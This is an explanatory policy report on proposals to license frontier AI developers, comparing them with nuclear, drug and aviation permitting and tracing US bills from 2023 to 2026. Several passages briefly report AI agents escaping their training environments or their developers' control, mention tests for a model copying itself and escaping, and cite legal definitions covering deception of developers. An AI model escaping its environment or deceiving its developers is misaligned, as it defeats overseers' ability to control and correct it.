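# Licensing Frontier AI Developers: Proposals, Precedents from Nuclear Power, Drugs and Aviation, and Effects on the Pace of AI

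## What does it mean to license an AI developer?

Licensing AI developers is a proposed form of regulation that would require a company to get a government agency's permission before training, using or releasing its most capable AI models. People in the field call these frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to issue such licenses. Licensing is usually compared with the permission systems already run by three US agencies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Much of the dispute is about whether licensing would slow AI down, and which companies it would slow.

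A license is a regulator's permission to do something that is illegal without it. The regulator can refuse, limit, suspend or withdraw that permission. The federal *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, uses the word more loosely and also counts a registration, charter or membership, so a lawyer could fairly call a mere filing a license. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) treats registration and licensing as separate. The narrower sense is more useful for studying the pace of AI, because an agency that cannot refuse permission has little means of slowing a company down.

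### One company under five rules

Alder, an imaginary company with revenue of several billion dollars a year, plans to train a model using 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations and sell access to it.

If the only rule is liability after harm, Alder needs no permission to train and sell its model. It pays if a court later finds that its carelessness injured someone. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for regulating frontier models along the lines of aircraft certification, treats negligence liability as an extra cost of the risks a developer takes. That cost can restrain Alder, but the effect depends on Alder's own estimate of what it might owe, and the amount is limited because a court cannot collect more than the company owns.

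Voluntary testing involves the government earlier. Alder lets federal evaluators test its model, such as those at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary testing framework and, according to a Hoover Institution paper, explicitly ruled out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. If the evaluators find something alarming, Alder may fix it, but it may also release the model immediately without doing so.

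Disclosure duties compel developers only to provide information. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company of Alder's size to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, by the day it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An honest summary would satisfy the reporting duty even if the results were frightening. The act also penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives it somewhat more force, although Alder writes that framework itself.

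The same New York law also requires large developers to register. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section published by the New York State Senate, bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement gives the company's identity, addresses, major owners and contacts. Alder must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. This resembles a license, but nothing in the section lets the office reject a complete and truthful statement because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share. The section takes effect on January 1, 2027.

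Under a license, Alder files its evidence and waits for the agency's agreement. Going ahead without it is an offense, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The agency can refuse, or it can agree subject to license conditions, which are duties Alder must keep meeting for the license to stay valid, such as protecting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) from theft. *Certified Safe* uses a related term, "approval regulation", for rules that prevent a product from being sold, and sometimes from being developed, until experiments on it have satisfied a regulator that it is safe. Guha and colleagues treat audits as a separate regime, but audits can be part of any of these arrangements, since an auditor checks claims and doesn't need the power to permit anything.

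### What a licensing law has to settle

A statute that said only that frontier developers need a license would leave nearly everything open, including what the license covers. Congress could require a license for Alder as a firm, based on its security and management, or for the data center where it trains, the training run, or the finished model. Licensing the firm might take only one review, while licensing each model would require a new review every time. Existing agencies license more than one kind of thing. The NRC licenses plants and, as its draft rules for newer reactors set out, the people who operate them. The FAA's regulations, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rulebook, provide separately for approvals of designs, approvals of production and certificates for aircraft. These approvals build on each other. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates* page, a manufacturer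 with an approved factory can get the certificate for each new aircraft without having to show anything more.

The law also needs a trigger that Alder can recognize before it acts. For drugs, the trigger is shipment. A company may not ship an unapproved drug across state lines so, as an FDA procedure explains, it must request an exemption through an investigational new drug application before it can test the drug on people.

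The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is thin. USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies* states the general American rule that an applicant must prove eligibility to the agency's satisfaction. This rule would put Alder at a serious disadvantage if tests of its model were inconclusive. Legislators can lighten the burden by letting an application take effect if the agency does nothing. According to an FDA manual, an application to run a drug trial takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency objects. But the company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

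The standard of proof for a license can be a broad judgment or something closer to a checklist. The NRC's rule on the *Issuance of operating license*, in the eCFR, calls for "reasonable assurance" that a plant can run without endangering public health and safety, and the agency's new eCFR rules for advanced reactors repeat the phrase. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, read the underlying statute as requiring a positive finding of "adequate protection" before a reactor operates. Aircraft certification is closer to a checklist. According to *Certified Safe*, the FAA and the manufacturer design ground and flight tests that together show the aircraft meets federal rules. An applicant can predict the outcome of a checklist much better than that of a broad judgment, but someone has to be able to write the list. *Certified Safe* counts writing a sufficiently complete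 list of requirements for AI among the unsolved problems of its own scheme.

Changes after approval matter more for Alder than for an electric utility, because developers alter their models far more often than utilities alter reactors. Under the NRC's rule on *Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the eCFR, a plant's owner may modify it without a license amendment if the modification meets certain criteria. For example, it must not raise the frequency of a known accident more than minimally or make a new type of accident possible. The owner keeps a written evaluation and reports such changes at least every 24 months. A comparable rule for AI would have to specify how much further training turns an approved model into a new one. Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the European and state laws they examined leave most of that judgment to the developer.

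Finally, the law has to specify how a license ends. The US Code's *Revocation of licenses* (2021) allows the NRC to revoke a license for a material false statement, for conditions that would have justified refusing it, and for failure to build or run the plant on the agreed terms. The US Code also allows the commission to enter a plant and operate it in cases of extreme importance to national defense or public safety. For drug trials, the FDA can impose a clinical hold, which its *IND Application Procedures* define as an order to delay a proposed study or suspend one under way. Suspending Alder's license could force it to cut off access to a model on its own servers, but if Alder had published the weights, other people would still have copies.

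| | NRC (nuclear plants) | FDA (drugs) | FAA (aircraft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | The plant; each reactor operator | Each trial in people; each drug | The design; the factory; each aircraft |
| Trigger | Building a plant, then running it | Testing on people, then sale | Producing under an approved design, then flight |
| Burden of proof | Applicant | Applicant, but a trial may start after 30 days if the FDA does not object | Applicant |
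| Standard | Reasonable assurance of public health and safety | For trials, no unreasonable risk to participants; for sale, safety and effectiveness | Compliance with airworthiness rules |
| Changes | License amendment first, unless the change passes the tests for minor effect | Amendments to trial plans; prior approval for major changes to a drug | Approval of design changes, with fuller review of major ones |
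| Suspension | Suspension or revocation; in emergencies, takeover of the plant | Clinical hold; withdrawal of approval | Suspension or revocation of certificates; grounding |

The NRC column may soon be out of date. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to rewrite its requirements for nearly every stage of a plant's life, from design approval to decommissioning, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February 26, 2027 as the expected publication date for the final rule.

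### Where the gates would sit

A frontier model goes through four main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network on a vast body of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer trains it further, through methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to make it into an assistant, a programming tool or another useful product. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model inside the company, including for AI research, before or without releasing it publicly. At release, the developer makes the model available to customers or the public.

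Two kinds of gate could interrupt this sequence:

*training gate* → pretraining → post-training → internal deployment → *release gate* → release

A release gate requires approval before a developer releases a model, but not before it trains the model or uses it internally. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill of September 2025, is a release gate. As Kwon and Casper read it, the bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its ban on deployment without compliance would not cover a model used only internally, because it defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody. Alder could run such a model internally for years without violating the ban.

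How much that matters depends on what companies do with models they have not released. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions with fewer safeguards and wider powers, including the ability to modify experimental code and launch training runs. They cite a statement by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. They argue that internal use shapes everything the public later sees. If they are right, a licensing requirement at release would delay Alder's customers much more than its researchers.

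A training gate requires approval before training starts, or before it passes a set point. *Certified Safe* proposes a Training Authorization, for which Alder would submit details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, and proof of agreed security measures. The main argument for requiring approval this early is the risk of theft. A finished model is a file of weights, and a foreign government that copied the file would have the model even if Alder never released it. But the agency would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, based largely on the applicant's forecast.

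A law could also require approval before a developer deploys a model internally, but it is hard to say when internal deployment begins. Staff may start by experimenting with a model and gradually come to rely on it. New York's act calls for large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company but, as Kwon and Casper note, does not define the word.

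### Training compute as the trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb puts it, for pretraining, at six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable weights) times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of data takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26, operations. Thirty thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need a little over three months. The RAISE Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

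Alder's example shows why legislators like to use compute as the measure. Alder knows N and D before it begins training, so it knows whether the law applies, and using thirty thousand chips for three months is hard to hide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists these advantages: there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, developers can estimate it in advance, and the data center's operator may be able to verify it. A high threshold also spares small companies, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out.

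Compute is a much weaker measure of danger, and a fixed threshold can end up either too high or too low. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from fewer operations, so dangerous models may in time fall below it. *Certified Safe* notes that a model with 7 billion parameters, released in late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, the largest runs grow sixteenfold in two years, and fairly ordinary models can cross a threshold that once caught only the leading ones. The paper adds that regulators still rely on figures the companies report themselves.

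Developers can also get around the compute threshold. Guha and colleagues suggest that a company might train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs. A company could also use more compute after training, by letting the finished model work longer on each question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds do not cover compute used in this way. The California report concludes that training compute, if a law uses it at all, may serve best as a first filter that is easy to apply. Under that design, Alder's 3 × 10^26 operations would bring its model to the agency's attention, and the agency would use other evidence to decide whether to grant the license.

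## Who called for AI licensing in 2023, and what did they propose?

The best-known call for licensing came on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, in March. The other witnesses were Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent industry critic, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. All three asked for regulation. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them, according to *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023).

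### The hearing of May 2023

Altman's request grew firmer over the day. In the written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a threshold of capability. Registration alone, as in New York, would be a much weaker rule. In the opening statement, Altman mentioned licensing and testing but not registration. When Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness what they would do as "queen or king for a day", Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could take the license away.

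The agency would also set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models should require a license. Altman said training compute was the easiest measure, but the threshold might have to rise or fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to list capabilities, though that would be harder. His two impromptu examples were the ability to change a person's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. The first would be difficult to test for, because almost any fluent text persuades somebody. Under either approach, Altman wanted small companies,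 researchers and open-source projects to be exempt from licensing.

Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where a company needs a license from a commission to build a plant. Graham argued that a company that could lose its license has a strong reason to behave well. When Graham asked whether AI tools should need a license too, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." Pillsbury, a law firm that summarized the hearing, listed Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Senator Mazie Hirono was less sure, and could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for such a general tool. Altman answered that the scheme was meant for AI as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, rather than for the models of 2023. Altman thought getting there might take a long time.

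Marcus took the FDA as a model. He told Kennedy that somebody should examine a product before a company introduces it to a hundred million people. To get a license, the developer would have to make a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. Qualified outside scientists would review it. Marcus also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. This was stricter than Altman's plan in one respect, because weighing benefits against harms gives a regulator much more room to refuse a license than a list of tests does. But Marcus would have required the review only before "widespread deployment", so a company could have trained a dangerous model and used it internally without review. Altman's written request also covered development.

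Montgomery proposed "precision regulation", which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, and companies would have to assess and disclose how their systems performed. Asked whether the country needed a new agency, Montgomery said, "I don't think so." Asked whether anyone should need a license to produce these tools, Montgomery said, "some of them potentially, yes". Montgomery wanted to rely on existing regulators because they could deal with present risks while Congress was still designing a new body. Senator Christopher Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and many of the necessary legal powers. Hirono made the more basic objection that a model that writes a joke can also write material for election fraud, so rules based on use are hard to apply to a model with thousands of uses. This is a good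 objection to relying on use-based rules alone, but it does not show that licensing would work better.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 the subcommittee's chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The one-page document, from Blumenthal's office, has five clauses.

The licensing clause would create an independent oversight body. Developers would have to register with it if they built "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators thus combined Altman's criterion, capability, with Montgomery's, use. This made the clause very broad, because many companies that sell facial recognition do no work on frontier AI.

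To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. It would also register information about its models. The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it. The body would also monitor technical progress and economic effects such as changes in employment. Its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, meant to make it harder for the industry to capture the agency or hire away its officials.

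The liability clause would let both the oversight body and private individuals hold AI companies liable when their systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognized harms. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. The remaining clauses, which had little to do with licensing, called for export controls on advanced models and hardware, disclosure of training data and known limitations, a public database of incidents, and protections for consumers and children, including a right to human review of adverse decisions.

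Alder, the imaginary company from the previous section, could not have worked out from the framework whether it needed a license. The framework gave GPT-4 as an example but set no threshold of compute or capability. It also left unclear when Alder would need permission. Companies "developing" models would have had to register, which suggests they needed permission early in development. But the only testing the framework mentioned was before deployment, which suggests they needed permission only for release, so Alder might have been free to train any model.

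The framework's most important omission was a standard for refusing a license. Alder had to maintain a testing program, but the results did not have to be good, so Alder would have met the testing condition even if the tests had found that its model could help someone design a pathogen. The oversight body would have had no ground under the framework for refusing the license. The framework also did not mention withdrawing a license, a power that Altman and Graham had both wanted. Congress could have turned the framework into a strict licensing law or into something close to New York's register. Hawley and Blumenthal made some of these choices two years later, in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

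### Earlier and parallel proposals

The FDA comparison was several years old when Marcus used it. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt (2017) argued that criminal law and lawsuits would not cope with complex algorithms, because their behavior is hard to predict and their harms are hard to trace to a responsible person. Tutt proposed a specialist federal agency and described a range of powers it could have. The lightest were classifying algorithms and setting performance standards. The agency could also require disclosure and, for the most dangerous algorithms, approval before sale. Tutt was writing before large language models, and the proposal covered many kinds of algorithm across the economy, without a special category for the most capable general-purpose systems.

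Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* nine days after the hearing. The company divided AI into three layers, from applications at the top through models to data centers at the bottom, and proposed different rules for each. Most applications would remain under existing laws and regulators. A new agency would license the most capable models and the operators of the data centers that run them. Licensing data center operators was a practical addition to Altman's proposal, since data centers are much easier to inspect than software, but it would also have made large cloud companies, including Microsoft, official gatekeepers.

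The most careful proposal came in July, in a paper whose 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gave three reasons why frontier models need their own rules. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and copies can spread quickly. The paper called for standards, for registration and reporting to show the government what developers are doing, and for a way to make developers comply. Licensing was one option for securing compliance, presented as a preventive alternative to penalties after the fact. The paper suggested that the government might require a license for wide deployment and potentially for development too, which was much more tentative than what Altman told Kennedy.

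### The critics of 2023

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, responded in June 2023 with *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They argued that licensing would protect the leading companies, because an application costs roughly the same for a large company as for a newcomer, and only the large company can easily pay for lawyers, testers and months of waiting. They also argued that the agency would come to depend on the licensed companies for expertise. Thierer and Chilson stressed that licensing would delay some useful products and prevent others, a harm that is hard to see because nobody can identify the people who would have benefited. They preferred to let courts and existing agencies act against actual harms.

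Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made a different argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), written partly in response to Anderljung and colleagues. He compared a model to a computer or a pen, a general tool whose safety depends on how people use it. A developer therefore cannot guarantee that a model is safe, especially after publishing its weights, since anyone who has them can retrain it. If the law required such a guarantee, developers could comply only by keeping the weights private. A few licensed companies, and governments with influence over them, would then have the full models, while everyone else paid to use restricted versions. Howard thought this imbalance of power was itself a serious danger, and that a society with wide access to AI could defend itself better.

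Supporters of licensing replied mainly by pointing to the threshold. In an essay written the same month as the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Under their scheme, a student or a startup with a small model would need no license. This answers much of Thierer and Chilson's complaint as long as the threshold stays well above what small companies can build. A threshold set in compute would need regular revision to stay that high.

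However, the threshold does not help a company that wants to publish the weights of a frontier model, which was Howard's main concern. The best reply to him is the point Anderljung and colleagues made about copies, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. Howard's objection is strong if defenders with the same model could stop its worst misuse. It is weaker for a pathogen, because a single success might do enormous harm before anyone could respond. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous frontier models would become, and in 2023 neither had much evidence.

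### Altman's position since 2023

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe and require developers to get government approval in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Fortune (2025) contrasted this hearing with the one two years earlier, and quoted Altman's advice to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which had also proposed licenses in 2023, testified at the same hearing.

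Altman's written testimony in 2023 had asked for requirements on releasing models above a threshold, and a license to release a model is a form of prior approval. He could defend the change by pointing to his answer to Hirono, that licensing was for much more powerful systems than those of the day, but he had at least stopped asking Congress to prepare a licensing requirement.

*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing people familiar with his message, reports that Altman went to Washington in June 2026 and again urged lawmakers to reject proposals that would require federal approval before a model's public launch. He wanted them to fund testing at the Commerce Department instead, with more scientists who understood cybersecurity and biological weapons. The government would learn more about each model but would gain no power to block it.

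By September, Altman had shifted his emphasis from the release of models to their training. In posts on September 14, reported in Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), he welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" but said OpenAI would not wait for legislation. He conceded that companies' older safety policies had focused on releasing finished models and had missed what happens during development. OpenAI now wrote safety cases before training runs that it expected to "significantly increase capability". A week later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports.

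Altman and Brockman, now OpenAI's president, went further on November 30, 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presented limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people as a way to preserve human control. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes the statement's two principles, that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

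To measure progress, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to those that did not. Downes called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment.

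Altman now wants developers to prove more than he asked for in 2023, and to prove it earlier, but he no longer proposes an agency to judge the proof. A duty to demonstrate safeguards before going past a threshold is close to a training gate, and it would become a license if a regulator could reject the demonstration. Without a regulator, OpenAI would decide whether its own evidence was good enough, or rival companies would decide for each other. Other companies have moved in the same direction. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in a December 2 column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

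## How did the 2023 framework turn into the bills of 2025 and 2026?

Congress never turned the Blumenthal–Hawley framework into a licensing law. The two senators' 2025 bill replaced the license with mandatory testing. In July 2026, House members proposed licensing auditors instead of developers, and in December a senator introduced a bill that would require approval before release. How much any of these bills would slow a developer depends on what, if anything, the government could block and by what standard.

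### From a license to a test

A separate group of senators, led by the Republican Mitt Romney, stayed closest to Altman's original idea. In April 2024 Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework under which a developer would need a license to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The regulator could have refused a license only if the model lacked enough safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It could also have granted tiered licenses, allowing a developer to publish the weights of a low-risk model but offer a riskier one only to vetted customers. In December 2024 the group introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney left the Senate.

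By then, federal officials had come to worry more about discouraging AI development and opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The remaining agreement was mostly about requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own bill, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Alder, the imaginary company with a run of 3 × 10^26, could easily tell that the law applied. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect, so the threshold would be slow to follow improvements in algorithms.

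The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program. Alder would have to take part and supply whatever the program needed, including the model's weights if asked. Government testers would run classified tests, attack the model as a skilled adversary would, and give Alder a formal report. They would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a term that covers loss of control and deception of the developer, as well as the erosion of civil liberties and healthy labor markets.

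S. 2938 makes testing compulsory but does not create a license. Section 4 bars a company from deploying a covered system unless it has taken part in the program and supplied the material, and neither duty depends on the test results. The bill sets no passing score, requires no finding by the secretary before release, and has no clause for refusing or withdrawing permission. If the tests showed that Alder's model could help someone build a biological weapon, Alder would get a report of that result and could release the model the next day. Press coverage made the bill sound like an approval system. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described developers having to submit their models for government testing before they could put them on the market.

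A determined energy secretary could still use the bill to hold up a release. It does not define "participate" or set a deadline for the tests, so the department might argue that a company was not participating until testing had finished, or might keep asking for more material. Alder could fight this in court, but the fine for a violation has no maximum and is at least $1 million a day. That is at least $365 million a year, a thousand times New York's fine for failing to register.

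The duty to cooperate also appears to start earlier than the ban. The bill counts a company as a developer once it starts a training run, so the department could demand the weights of a model that the company used only internally, even though the ban does not cover such models.

S. 2938 mentions licensing only as a subject for a later plan. Within 360 days, the secretary would send Congress a proposal for permanent oversight, recommending standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements" based on the test results. The program would also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

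In S. 2938, the senators kept pre-deployment testing and an interest in incidents and jobs from their 2023 framework. They dropped registration and licensing, the independent oversight body, the coverage of uses such as facial recognition, the liability clause and the role for state attorneys general. The bill was tougher in other ways: it gives the testing to the government and heavily penalizes refusal, whereas the framework had left testing to the developers and named no penalty. The bill would work well for finding out how dangerous models are, but it is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous one.

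### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan began in June 2026 with a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors licensed by the government. It would also override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

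This preemption of state laws drew criticism from both sides. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roy objected to Congress taking power from the states, not to AI regulation itself.

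On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, counted seven weeks from draft to bill and called that fast for Congress on any subject.

The July bill licenses auditors but doesn't require developers to have a license. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations by size. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Alder, with several billion dollars of revenue a year, would easily meet the revenue threshold, and it would have to retain an IVO if it had also spent the $10 billion. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, supporters argued that tying the rules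 to heavy spending would leave smaller innovators free to build.

The auditor would judge whether Alder's precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Gary Marcus proposed a similar standard to the Senate in 2023, but he wanted companies to meet it before they could deploy a product widely. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes no requirement that a release wait for a favorable audit. The auditor would recommend corrections and, if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary.

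Auditors would have some reason to be strict. The government would have to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified fell short, unless it had reported the problem and proposed an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. That should produce candid reports, but it might also make them very long, since an auditor could protect its license by writing down every doubt.

The government could itself block a model through emergency orders, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. These orders could apply much earlier in a model's life than the ban in S. 2938, and violating one could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. But the secretary would bear the burden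 of proof and would have to justify the order at a hearing if Alder asked for one.

The trigger for such an order is not entirely clear. The text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several kinds of incident. It then defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present for years without causing harm, so a secretary could stretch this definition to cover any model with a dangerous capability. But a court might well give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, which would make the power narrow.

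The bill also let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could have extended the law to dangerous models trained with less compute. The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so states could not have covered those models either.

### The Senate talks and the companies' proposals

Pressure for a vote grew in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Adam Schiff (2026), a Democrat from California, praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week.

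The existing bills had stalled in both chambers. Three Senate bills had no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026): Hawley's safety bill, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, and the bill that Kennedy was about to introduce. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven House bills had reached the floor by September 17.

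*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was discussing a separate bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were considering a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and a government power to block the release of certain models judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court, and the bill would override state laws. The negotiators had not settled how strong the blocking power would be or who would run the tests. Cruz's involvement was notable because he had asked Altman in 2025 how harmful it would be to require government approval in advance.

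Safety groups wanted more, and on September 16 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, Public Citizen and other groups, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, a federal minimum that states could exceed, and more examination of models before companies deployed them, including for internal use. The letter did not ask for licenses, and the groups seem to have cared more about who writes the safety standard than about whether a developer needs a permit.

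OpenAI's position relied on government testing. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June, pointed out that federal agencies have classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities that no company can match, and that developers already worked with CAISI on evaluations before deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzed the blueprint and found that its deployment gate would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The blueprint also assumed a new industry of private assessors, but the institute suggested that the government might do the work faster and more independently itself, since there are only about five frontier labs.

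Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill that Politico published on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft set out "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

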